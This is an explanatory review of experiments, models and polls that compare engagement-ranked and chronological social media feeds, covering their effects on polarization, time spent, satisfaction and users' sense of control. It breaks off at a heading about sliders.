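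*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, and measured their effect on affective polarization. This is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than the other. On average, the alternative rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. They narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

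Detecting effects this small requires large samples. With 1,000 people in each of two groups and a single survey, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.09 SD either side of the estimate. This interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, so an estimate of zero would not rule out a true effect of 0.05 SD. Narrowing the margin to 0.03 SD would take about 8,500 people per group, or fewer if researchers also surveyed them beforehand and adjusted for their earlier answers.

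Participants do not always keep the feed that researchers assign them. An intention-to-treat effect is the difference between the groups as assigned, including people who switched back. Leaving those people out would bias the comparison, because they probably liked their assigned feed least.

Suppose assignment changes the feed of 80% of people, and the difference between the groups is 0.10 SD. If assignment has no effect on the other 20%, the whole difference comes from the 80%.

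0.10 = (0.80 × effect) + (0.20 × 0)

effect = 0.10 ÷ 0.80 = 0.125 SD

The intention-to-treat effect of 0.10 SD is the average effect of assigning people to the new feed, and 0.125 SD is the average effect on those whose feed changed because of the assignment. The second figure would be wrong if assignment also affected people whose feed didn't change, for example by annoying those who ignored the request. It also may not apply to people whose feed didn't change, because they might have reacted differently to the new one. The calculation is less straightforward for someone who sees the new feed on a laptop and the old one on a phone.

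An intention-to-treat effect covers only the people researchers include in the analysis. Of the 17,095 people who installed their extension, Stray and colleagues analysed the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. They found no sign that dropout differed between the groups, which supports the comparison. But the results may not apply to people who would remove such an extension within days.

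### Limits that many studies share

Most extension studies cover only desktop browsers, because phone apps are much harder to modify. Piccardi and colleagues point out that participants who also use their phones see the unaltered feed there, which dilutes the effect. Desktop users may also differ from other users.

Volunteers rarely represent all of a platform's users. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Random assignment makes the groups comparable with each other, but not representative of the platform's users.

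Participants may notice that their feed has changed, especially if it switches to chronological order. People who already believe that chronological feeds give them more control might report feeling more control for that reason alone. This is a bigger problem for survey answers than for records of time spent.

Many experiments are short. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X lasted ten days, but Stray and colleagues cite evidence that users take about three months to adjust to a change in a platform. A short test may capture users' initial annoyance or interest in something new and miss slower changes, such as following different accounts.

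Platforms can also change their algorithms without notice during or after a study. The 2020 audits describe a version of Twitter's ranking that X has since replaced. X now ranks its Following tab by default, so anyone repeating Morosini and colleagues' comparison without changing that setting would be comparing two ranked feeds.

Changing the feed for a few people has almost no effect on what everyone posts. If 1,000 users of a large platform switch to a chronological feed, publishers and politicians will keep writing for the ranked feed that everyone else uses. They might post more often if everyone switched. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them, partly because creators would adapt, but their experiment could not test this.

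A company could better estimate what would happen if everyone switched feeds by assigning whole clusters of connected users to the same feed, so that most of a person's friends switched too. However, accounts with followers in many clusters would still have little reason to change what they post. Researchers have mostly had to rely on simulations to study a switch by all users.

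## Time spent and engagement

Platforms measure how much people use a feed in several ways. Time spent is the number of minutes a person has the feed open, and scrolling is the number of posts they pass. Reactions are deliberate responses, such as likes, comments, reposts and clicks. Return visits measure how often the person comes back, whether later that day or the following month. Companies tend to call all of these engagement, but a new feed can raise one measure and lower another.

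Time per day is the number of visits multiplied by their average length. For example, someone with a ranked feed might open an app four times a day for eight minutes each time, a total of 32 minutes. With a chronological feed, the same person might check for new posts six times a day but stay only four minutes each time, a total of 24 minutes. Time spent would fall by 25% even though visits rose by 50%.

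The number of reactions depends on how many posts people see. For example, someone who likes 10 of 200 posts in a ranked feed and 6 of 120 in a chronological feed gives 40% fewer likes in the chronological feed, but likes 5% of the posts in both. By that measure, the posts are equally appealing.

### The 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram

Much of the experimental evidence on time spent comes from the 2020 US presidential election, when Meta worked with academics to change the feeds of consenting users. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared Facebook and Instagram users who were moved to chronological feeds for three months with users who kept the default ranked feeds. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

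According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), Meta invited people to take part in the studies through notices at the top of their feeds in August 2020. Participants had to be adults living in the United States. The researchers asked them to complete five surveys, share records of their activity on the platform, and allow tracking of their internet use elsewhere.

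Few people accept such invitations. In a companion experiment that hid reposts on Facebook, 193,880 people consented out of 14.6 million invited, or about one in 75. To make the averages more representative, the researchers weighted participants by traits such as predicted ideology, number of friends and days active. Weighting can correct for these traits, but not for other factors that influenced who consented.

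Meta's involvement also raised questions about the studies' independence. The company could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Michael Wagner, a professor the project appointed as an observer, called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but concluded that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

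### How much less time people spent

Participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average monthly user in the United States, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more than that average. The chronological group therefore spent about 21% less time than the ranked group (1.37 / 1.73 ≈ 0.79). Iyer's primer reports a 73% fall, but that figure compares the ranked group with average users.

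The 21% fall appears to be for Facebook, because the companion experiment on reposts ran only there and its control group also spent 73% more time than the average user. In that experiment, people whose feeds contained no reposts spent 64% more time than the average user, about 5% less than the control group. Changing the order of the feed therefore reduced time spent about four times as much as removing all reposts.

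People with chronological feeds also liked, commented on and reshared fewer posts. They spent some of the time they saved on other apps. Their time on TikTok rose by 36% and on YouTube by 20%, or 2.19 and 5.63 hours over the three-month study. That is about one and a half extra minutes a day on TikTok and just under four on YouTube. The percentage is larger for TikTok because participants used it less at the start. The group without reposts did not spend significantly more time on other apps.

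These results may understate the effect a chronological feed would have today. In 2020 Instagram had not yet begun adding more recommended posts to the feed, so the experiment mainly tested a change in the order of posts. A chronological feed of followed accounts would now also remove many recommended posts, which are much of what keeps people scrolling.

However, all the participants who switched had been using ranked feeds, so some of the fall may reflect the disruption of losing a familiar feed. An experiment that also moves people in the opposite direction can help check this. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this on X by turning ranking on for some users and off for others.

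### What people saw instead

The chronological feeds contained larger shares of political posts and of posts from sources classed as untrustworthy. On Facebook, they contained a smaller share of uncivil posts. The last column is calculated from the average shares and relative changes given by the Center for Social Media and Politics.

| Type of post | Platform | Average share of feed | Change with chronological feed | Resulting share |
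|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Facebook | 13.5% | +15.2% | 15.6% |
| Political | Instagram | 5.3% | +4.8% | 5.6% |
| From untrustworthy sources | Facebook | 2.6% | +68.8% | 4.4% |
| From untrustworthy sources | Instagram | 1.3% | +22.1% | 1.6% |
| Uncivil | Facebook | 3.2% | −43% | 1.8% |
| Uncivil | Instagram | 1.6% | No decrease | – |

The largest relative change, in untrustworthy sources on Facebook, amounts to fewer than two extra posts in every hundred.

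Because people spent less time on Facebook, they could see fewer posts of a given type even if that type made up more of their feed. If the number of posts they saw fell by 21%, in line with time spent, they would have seen about 9% fewer political posts, even though the political share rose. They would also have seen about 34% more posts from untrustworthy sources and about 55% fewer uncivil posts. These totals are rough because people may scroll faster or slower in a chronological feed.

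The chronological feed also made Facebook less politically one-sided. Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of the feed to 48.1%, and posts from sources on the opposite side also fell, from 20.7% to 18.7%. The remainder, which includes posts from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences, grew from about a quarter of the feed to a third.

The researchers had expected chronological feeds to reduce polarization, political knowledge and political participation, but found no significant effect on any of these. People in the two groups disagreed about issues to a similar extent, felt similarly about the two parties, knew about as much about the news, and reported voting at similar rates.

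There are several possible reasons. Joshua Tucker of New York University, who co-led the project, told Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that the results might have been different after two years instead of three months, and that people were also getting plenty of election news from television and radio. Most of the participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which affected what those friends found and shared. Ranking could also affect attitudes by changing what people choose to post, but *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* points out that the experiment could not detect such an effect.

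### The dispute over the ranked feed

During the experiment, Meta introduced emergency measures around the election that changed how the control group's feed was ranked. In 2024, researchers outside the project argued that this undermined the comparison.

They used another Meta dataset to count how often users saw articles from trustworthy and untrustworthy news outlets in the year around the experiment. Views of trustworthy outlets rose relative to views of untrustworthy ones from election day, 3 November 2020, until 8 March 2021. If the experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, as another of the project's feed experiments did, this shift covered 51 of its 91 days.

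The critics focused on the finding that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. This is the same difference as the 68.8% increase in the table, because if the chronological share is 1.688 times the ranked share, the ranked share is about 41% below the chronological one. Much of the difference could have come from the emergency measures, so it may not show that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from untrustworthy sources, as readers might conclude.

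Suppose untrustworthy sources normally made up 3.5% of the ranked feed, and the measures lowered their average share to 2.6%. The chronological feed's share of 4.4% would then be 69% higher than the ranked feed's during the experiment, but only 26% higher in ordinary times.

The journal *Science*, which had published the experiment, ran an editorial on the dispute and an online letter from the original authors. According to Courthouse News, Wagner told the journal's editor-in-chief, H. Holden Thorp, that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. When asked whether the company should have been more forthcoming, he said the episode did not help the company when so many people were looking for things it had hidden. Meta told Thorp that it had been open about the measures.

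The criticism weakens some findings more than others. Meta assigned people to feeds at random, so the experiment still shows how a chronological feed compared with the ranked feed of late 2020. The figures for untrustworthy content are the least likely to apply at other times. The lack of an effect on attitudes is also harder to generalise, because a ranked feed without the emergency measures might have affected people differently. The criticism applies less to the fall in time spent. The measures could explain that fall only if they had made the ranked feed much more absorbing than usual, and there is no obvious reason why showing fewer untrustworthy sources would do that.

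### What a higher position does by itself

Switching to a chronological feed changes the position of nearly every post. In the Reddit experiment, Chan and colleagues changed only the position of posts. Moving a post from the top to places six to ten cut its odds of being picked by about 40%.

A 40% fall in the odds of picking a post is smaller than a 40% fall in the number of people who pick it. If 25% of people pick a post at the top, the odds are 25 to 75, or 0.33. Cutting the odds by 40% gives 0.20, which means that about 17% of people pick the post, a third fewer than before.

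Each participant saw three sets of posts and had two minutes to choose from each. They then rated six posts from each set, including some they had not picked. A post's position made no significant difference to its ratings, and few people named position as a reason for their choices. Hiding the numbers of votes and comments in some of the screenshots also made no significant difference, perhaps because all the posts were already popular.

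A post near the top of a feed gets more clicks even though people do not think any better of it, so a click is not always a sign that someone likes a post. Ranking software that learned from those clicks without correcting for position would overestimate the post's appeal and might keep it near the top.

The experiment cannot show whether a better order would keep people reading for longer. Participants had to pick one to three posts from each set, so a post that gained attention mostly took it from the others. They also chose from screenshots and could not open the posts or leave for another app. The experiment does show that a post's position affects how people divide their attention within a feed, while the Meta experiment shows that the type of feed affects the total attention people give it.

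### Mosseri's case against chronological feeds

In September 2026, Instagram head Adam Mosseri told reporters in Australia that "the average user experience gets much worse" in a chronological feed (Schoon, 2026, *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*). The Australian government had just proposed requiring platforms to offer every user a feed limited to the accounts they follow. Mosseri said that only a "very vocal minority" preferred chronological feeds (Yildirim, 2026, *Instagram Exec Thinks People Don’t Actually Want A Chronological Feed*).

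Instagram's head said that when people turn ranking off, engagement can fall by as much as 50% and their satisfaction scores drop sharply, according to The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*. The 50% figure is an upper limit, so it does not show the typical effect. It is also hard to compare with the 21% fall in the 2020 experiment, because that experiment measured time spent. If the figure describes people who chose to turn ranking off, some of them may have done so because they wanted to use Instagram less.

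Mosseri's explanation was that companies, brands and publishers crowd out people's friends by posting more often. A chronological feed does favour accounts that post often.

A feed could keep busy accounts from dominating it, without predicting what each user will like, by showing only the latest post from each account per day. In the earlier example of ten accounts, this would reduce the busy account's share of posts from 69% to 10%. The Next Web argues that Instagram helped create the problem because its ranked feed rewarded professional accounts for posting so much. Even if that is right, those accounts might not post less if the ranking were removed.

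Mosseri also argued that creators lose out, because when people use the app less, there is less reach to share among those who post. He said creators become angrier as their reach falls. But a fall in total use does not reduce everyone's reach equally. If people see 21% fewer posts, an account still gains views if its share of the feed grows by more than about 27%. For example, an account whose share rises from 1% to 1.5% gains about 19% more views. In the 2020 experiment, untrustworthy sources on Facebook increased their share by more than enough to gain views. Mosseri's description of who fills a chronological feed suggests that brands that post often might also gain, while friends and less active creators might lose out.

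Use of Instagram's existing chronological option is weak evidence of whether only a "vocal minority" would like a chronological feed. When the company brought the option back in 2022, users had to select it every time they wanted it. Critics say Instagram does little to advertise it, and Mosseri conceded that the company could make it easier to find.

### Does less use mean that people like it less?

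Mosseri's critics objected that a fall in use is not a sign of harm. The Next Web pointed out that Australian legislators see heavy use as part of the problem, so they want the fall he warned about. *Australia's proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that communications minister Annika Wells argued in a speech that platforms had optimised feeds for engagement and attachment, "not for well-being".

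This objection addresses only part of Mosseri's argument, because he also said people were less satisfied. If Instagram's surveys support this claim, they are better evidence for his view than the fall in engagement. But The Next Web noted that he did not mention well-being, regret or how people feel after using the app. Someone can rate a feed highly while using it and still wish they had stopped sooner.

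Time spent cannot show which feed serves people better, because people stop scrolling for different reasons. Suppose two people switch from a ranked feed to a chronological one, and each goes from 25 minutes a day to ten. The first wants news of her friends. She reads their new posts until she reaches the ones she saw yesterday, then closes the app satisfied. The second also wants news of his friends, but he follows so many brands that he gives up before finding any of his friends' posts. He is worse off and she is not, although their time fell by the same amount.

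More time is just as hard to interpret. People may stay longer because the posts are good, because each post is just interesting enough to keep them scrolling, or because the post they came for is far down the feed. Meta's AI leads people to spend more time on Instagram, which the company has presented as a success, but any of these reasons could explain the increase.

Some of the people who moved from the chronological feed to TikTok and YouTube in 2020 were probably still looking for entertainment, since they would have had less reason to spend more time on other apps if they had left only because they had seen everything they wanted. This fits Mosseri's claim that they had become less interested in the feed. But both apps also recommend videos by predicting what will hold a viewer's attention. People may have gone there because they enjoyed the videos, or out of a habit of filling spare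 moments with whatever was easiest to keep watching.

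## Satisfaction: what people click and what they say they want

Clicks, likes and viewing time are evidence of revealed preference, meaning what a person's choices suggest they want. Stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. The two often agree, but someone might watch a video of a street fight to the end and then say in a survey that they would rather not see such videos. A platform that counts only viewing time will show that person more videos of fights.

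Satisfaction also depends on whether people are judging individual posts, the feed or the platform. Someone can want each post in a feed and still dislike the feed, because the posts are all about the same football match or a friend's news is missing. Someone can also like the feed but not the platform, because they meant to spend ten minutes there and stayed an hour. A survey about individual posts will miss both complaints.

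### How more use can mean less value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of people who do things they do not, on reflection, want to do. In their example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping someone takes it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, a refill would probably be welcome.

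Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts only to the post on the screen. If the post appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave; otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing how long the impulsive self is likely to keep scrolling. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones.

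The model uses four quantities:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time it takes to read a post.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that a post appeals to the impulsive self, a quality that the researchers call "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self still wants to read. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and the user gains v − W from each. In the second, the reflective self no longer wants to read, but the impulsive self keeps going. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) posts on average, and the user loses W on each, because the posts no longer have any value and the user could be doing something else.

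posts seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9. The first phase then lasts ten posts and is worth 10 × 0.5 = 5. If p is 0, the user leaves at that point. If p is 0.8, the user scrolls through another four posts on average, which makes the session 40% longer but reduces its value by 4, from 5 to 1.

More interesting posts could lengthen the session just as much. If the reflective self wanted to read 14 posts instead of 10, and p were 0, the session would also last 14 posts but would be worth 7. A platform that records only session length cannot distinguish between the two cases.

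Posts that are hard to stop reading may also be better posts. The last column of the table assumes that v rises with p, from 1.5 when p is 0 to 1.9 when p is 1.

| Chance that a post appeals to the impulsive self (p) | Posts seen | Value if v stays at 1.5 | Value if v rises with p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 80% | 14 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 19, if the user opened the app | −4 | −0.4 |

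In the last row, a session would leave the user worse off in both cases, so the reflective self stops opening the app. If a platform gradually raised p, sessions would get longer until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to quitting an addictive product "cold turkey".

They also prove that, in both cases, the value of p that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net gain. With v fixed at 1.5, sessions are longest when p is about 83%. The user then sees 15 posts, and the five unwanted ones cancel out everything gained from the first ten. When v rises with p, some appeal to impulse is good for the user, and the value of a session peaks when p is 50%.

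The platform in this model aims to give users as much value as possible but can observe only what they do. Removing the pressure to sell advertising would therefore not solve the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser extension designed purely to help users would have the same problem if it reordered posts using only their past activity.

The model helps to explain why the fall in time spent with chronological feeds is hard to interpret. A chronological feed might reduce p, because new posts from followed accounts run out, and also reduce v, because some of the best posts are far down. If p fell to 0 and v to 1.3, a session would last ten posts and be worth 3. It would be 29% shorter than the 14-post sessions in the table, but the user would gain 2 if the ranked session had been worth 1 and lose 1.2 if it had been worth 4.2.

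The model shows that more use can mean less value, but not how often it does. It also assumes that people correctly predict how much they will get from an average visit, so nobody in the model keeps returning to a feed that usually leaves them worse off. But people may open the app on impulse, in which case the harm could last longer than the model allows.

Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers induced people to stay off social media. Those people seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier, which suggests that at least some use has little value to the user. But the experiments compared using social media with not using it, so they cannot show whether one type of feed is better than another.

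### Rating posts from two Twitter feeds

A more direct approach is to show people posts from both types of feed and ask which they want. Smitha Milli and colleagues did this in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They recruited American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts, and paid each $10 for about half an hour's work.

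A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each participant's ranked timeline, covering the page so the participant did not see them yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the participant followed. They left out advertisements. On average, just over two posts appeared in both sets.

Participants then rated every post, with the two sets mixed in random order, which made it hard for them to favour one feed based on their general opinion of algorithms. Each person could take part up to four times over 17 days, and 806 people completed 1,730 sessions.

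For each post, participants rated how angry, anxious, happy and sad the author seemed, and how strongly the post made them feel each emotion. If they considered the post political, they said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the opposing side, and how it made them feel about people on the left and the right. To measure stated preference, the researchers asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like this one when they used Twitter. They could answer yes, no or indifferent.

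The ranked posts expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD), anxiety (0.23 SD) and sadness (0.22 SD) than the chronological ones, but not clearly more happiness. They also expressed more hostility towards the opposing political side (out-group animosity), by 0.24 SD.

The ranked posts had weaker effects on readers' own emotions. They made readers 0.27 SD angrier but also 0.12 SD happier, and readers felt 0.17 SD worse about the other political side after reading them. These were reactions to individual posts and may not last.

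The increase in anger is one of the largest effects in the experiment, but most posts in both feeds expressed no anger. On a scale from 0 to 4, average anger was about 0.35 in the chronological feed and 0.55 in the ranked feed. The researchers divided this difference by the spread of participants' averages, which vary less than individual posts do. Using the spread of individual posts would give a smaller effect, about 0.2 SD. Anger was much more common in political posts, where 62% of the ranked ones and 52% of the chronological ones expressed some. Hostility to the opposing side appeared in 46% of the ranked political posts and 38% of the chronological ones.

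Participants wanted slightly more of the ranked posts overall, but fewer of the political ones.

| Posts | Answer | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Wanted | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| All | Not wanted | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Political | Wanted | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Political | Not wanted | 16.2% | 22.0% |

Ranking has a large effect on how long people stay, but the overall preference for ranked posts was only 0.06 SD, or about one extra wanted post in every 46. For political posts, the preference was 0.18 SD lower in the ranked feed, so ranking must have done better on other subjects, such as entertainment or hobbies, to produce the small overall gain.

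One possible explanation is that people react to political posts that annoy them, and the software counts those reactions as interest. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, because the researchers did not record which posts participants clicked or liked. Instead, they compared participants' answers with the posts selected by software trained mainly to predict engagement.

The answers are also an imperfect measure of what people want. A participant might say no to an accurate report about a war because it is upsetting, or yes to a long article because they think a responsible person would read it. It is also unclear whether a participant asked about "tweets like" this one is judging the author, the subject or the tone.

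Participants also had to rate posts that they would normally have scrolled past. The ratings give the same weight to an unwanted post that takes half a second to skip and one that starts an argument lasting all evening, though the second is much worse for the user. A feed with more unwanted posts might therefore still be better, if those posts were easier to ignore.

### How far the results apply

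The experiment took place four months after Elon Musk bought Twitter. His posts appeared 1,387 times in the ranked sets and 151 times in the chronological ones. During the experiment, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had altered its code to boost his posts, which he denied. If the report was right, the results partly reflect a special rule for one account rather than engagement ranking in general.

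As in most extension studies, all the participants used a desktop browser. Among them, 53% were under 35 and about 77% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, so their ratings may not represent the more right-leaning audience that X later attracted.

Other checks support the main findings. When the researchers used the language model GPT-4 instead of participants to judge the posts, the results still showed more anger and hostility in the ranked feed, so these findings do not depend on how participants interpreted the posts. The results were also similar whether the researchers counted the first five posts in each feed, the first ten, or any number in between. However, the researchers cite a finding that users see about 30 posts in an average visit, and the difference between the feeds may be larger or smaller after the first ten.

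### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to simulate a feed based on stated preference. They pooled each participant's posts from both feeds, about twenty in all, and scored each post 1 if the participant wanted it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring posts formed the new feed, with ties broken at random.

The table compares this feed and a variant of it with Twitter's own ranking. All figures are differences from the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

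| Measure | Twitter's ranking | Ranking by stated preference | Stated preference, with ties broken against hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Hostility to the opposing side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Readers' happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Whether readers want such posts | +0.06 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

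The increase of 1.1 SD in the last row is to be expected, because the researchers chose the posts using the same answers they then used to judge the feed. A real platform would have to predict those answers before showing the posts, as Meta does with its "worth your time" surveys, and its predictions would often be wrong.

Ranking by stated preference removed most of the anger and hostility that Twitter's ranking had added, which suggests that the increase came partly from ranking for engagement and not from what people say they want. This simulated feed still contained slightly more anger and hostility than the chronological one, so participants did want some angry posts.

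People were also selective about which hostile posts they wanted. The simulated feed, based on what they said they wanted, was less hostile than Twitter's mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side, and therefore fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side made up 33% of its political posts, compared with 34% in Twitter's feed.

To fix this, the researchers changed how the simulation broke ties, subtracting half a point from any post that was hostile to the opposing side. A hostile post that the participant wanted then scored 0.5, below other wanted posts but above posts the participant was indifferent to.

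This small change had a large effect because so many posts were tied. Participants wanted nearly two-thirds of all posts, so a typical pool contained about 11 wanted posts for ten places. Suppose a pool has 12 wanted posts, three of them hostile. If the software picks ten at random, 2.5 of them will be hostile on average. If it picks the nine calm posts first, only one will be hostile, and the user will still want all ten. In the simulation, the new rule cut the share of political posts that attacked the other side from 33% to 17% and made the feed less hostile overall than the chronological one.

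A platform might not be able to get this reduction with so little loss of satisfaction. If its software predicted a 71% chance that a user would want one post and a 70% chance for another, there would be no tie to break, and the company would have to decide how much predicted satisfaction to give up for a less hostile feed.

However, a platform could choose from thousands of posts instead of twenty. Twitter's engagement ranking had already selected about half of the posts in the simulation, and Milli and colleagues suggest that the pool may have contained few respectful posts from the other side. People might want such posts if more were available, in which case ranking by stated preference would not need to narrow the feed so much.

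The simulation also could not show whether people would spend less time in either of the new feeds. The researchers suggest using survey answers to work out which kinds of engagement are good evidence of what people want, rather than abandoning engagement data.

### Which feed Americans say they prefer

Polls measure people's preferences for types of feed instead of individual posts. In 2026, 46% of Americans told the polling firm YouGov that they preferred chronological feeds, and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*.

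The poll's overall result doesn't necessarily conflict with the Twitter experiment, in which people slightly preferred the ranked posts, because the two studies measure different things. In the experiment, participants judged posts without knowing which feed they came from. People answering a poll judge the idea of a feed, and may be thinking about how much time they waste, whether they miss friends' posts, or whether they trust the company. Someone could prefer a chronological feed in general and still like more of the first ten posts in a ranked one.

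People who prefer one type of feed may also like the other. In an earlier poll, YouGov's *Social Media Preferences*, 76% of respondents rated chronological display as good and 48% said the same of an algorithm, so at least 24% rated both as good. The questionnaire described the algorithm as considering users' interests and behaviour, the popularity of posts and the engagement they receive. The algorithm might have won more support if it had been described only as finding posts users would enjoy.

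There are at least three explanations for why heavy users are keener on algorithms. The first is that they come to prefer them through habit. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian news report on the poll, says the data suggest that the most frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it.

The second is self-selection, in which the preference comes before the heavy use. Because ranked feeds are usually the default, people who like them have more reason to stay, while those who dislike them use the apps less or leave. The poll would then find that many heavy users like algorithms, even if nobody had changed their mind.

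The third is that heavy users actually benefit more from ranking. They may follow more accounts, and so have more posts to sort through. They also give the software more behaviour to learn from, which should make its predictions more accurate.

Age complicates all three explanations. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,156 American adults and found that under-30s preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. Under-30s were also more likely to report spending at least five hours a day on social media (43%, compared with 13% of older adults).

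These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap age could explain. Based on the two groups' combined answers, under-30s made up a little under a quarter of the sample, so they would have been about half of those who used social media for five hours or more. If preferences depended only on age, about 34% of these heavy users would have preferred an algorithm, midway between 51% and 16%. That is ten points above the 24% for all adults in that poll, while the heaviest users in the 2026 poll were 18 points above the average. Age might therefore explain roughly half of the gap, although the two polls may not have defined heavy use in the same way.

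Among under-30s, support for algorithmic feeds rose from 38% in March 2023 to 51% in January 2025, and the share spending at least five hours a day on social media rose from 32% to 43%. Habit could explain this, but so could better recommendations or a shift towards video apps, where few people would expect a chronological feed. Each poll surveyed different people, so the results cannot show whether any individual's preference changed.

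The inconsistent-preferences model does not resolve this either, because long sessions could mean that heavy users' reflective selves want to keep reading or that their impulsive selves will not stop. Heavy users' stated preference for the algorithm is some evidence against most of them feeling trapped by it, but that evidence is weaker if years of ranked feeds have shaped what they consider normal.

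An experiment could help separate the explanations by giving randomly chosen heavy users a chronological feed for several months and regularly asking which type of feed they prefer. If habit explains their preference, support for the algorithm should fade as they get used to the new feed. If they benefit from ranking, they should keep missing it and rate their time on the platform as less worthwhile. Self-selection would be harder to test this way because it depends on who becomes a heavy user. To test it, researchers would have to assign feeds to new users and see which of them stayed.

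## Perceived control over the feed

Perceived control is a user's sense of deciding what the feed shows, whether or not they actually do. Some people like chronological feeds because they feel more in control of them, and platforms now offer settings meant to give users of ranked feeds the same feeling. But a person can have a setting without using it, use one that does not work, or feel in control without having one.

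| User | Has the setting | Uses it | Setting works | Feels in control | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | Yes | No | She doesn't know the setting exists |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | He likes knowing that he could use it |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | An election had just ended, so political posts became rarer anyway |
| Dev | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Political posts fell from 30% of his feed to 20%, but he notices only the ones that remain |
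| Eva | No | – | – | Yes | She believes that the accounts she follows determine everything she sees |

Carla and Dev both draw the wrong conclusion because they cannot see the feed they would have had without the setting. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* that platforms seldom document exactly what a setting does or give users an easy way to check that it worked.

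### What users believe about ranking

Eslami and colleagues (2015) showed Facebook users a tool called FeedVis, which compared their News Feed with the unranked posts it was drawn from. Many participants had not known that Facebook curated the feed, as El Malki and colleagues recount. The paper's title quotes one of them: "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]". Someone who does not know that software ranks posts will look for another reason when a friend seems to have stopped posting.

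More people have probably heard of feed algorithms since then, but that doesn't mean they know how the algorithms work. Researchers call users' own explanations "folk theories". People act on these theories, and their actions affect the feed. A user who thinks that liking one football post will fill the feed with football may stop liking such posts, and the software may treat this as a loss of interest in football.

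Users are better at judging some features of their feeds than others. In the experiment on X by Wang and colleagues, participants who saw more conservative news sources described their timelines as more conservative. But those who saw more reliable sources rated the news they saw as slightly less credible. These are correlations, so they do not show that seeing reliable sources lowered the credibility ratings.

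Companies can also overstate how much control users have. Meta describes posts from friends, Pages and groups in the Facebook feed as "content you've chosen to see". Users have chosen those accounts, but Meta's AI system selects and orders the posts.

### Why Mastodon users like chronological order

A chronological feed follows a rule that users can understand and check. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 8 of the 11 Mastodon users interviewed about their feeds said they liked chronological order because it was transparent. One user could predict the order, although she could not change it. She said that after 12 hours away she could catch up on exactly those 12 hours, without wondering where the posts had gone.

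Engagement-ranked feeds on other platforms had made some participants feel powerless. Others saw advantages in both engagement-ranked and chronological feeds. One missed having software put the most relevant posts at the top. Some made little use of certain Mastodon feeds because they contained too many posts, so a transparent order did not always make a feed manageable.

Liu and colleagues then built a prototype called Braids.social, which combines Mastodon's feeds into a single, roughly chronological one. Users adjust sliders to set how much of it comes from each source. Ten other Mastodon users tried it in half-hour sessions. In one task, they had to set the sliders so that posts from a particular account appeared twice as often as trending posts. The researchers concluded that people might accept algorithmic curation more readily if the design deliberately revealed some of its workings,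 an approach known as "seamful design".

All 21 participants had already chosen a network whose main feeds are chronological, and the researchers recruited them through posts on that network. The interviews explain why some people value chronological order, but they cannot show how many Facebook or Instagram users would feel the same.

### Sliders that only shuffle the feed

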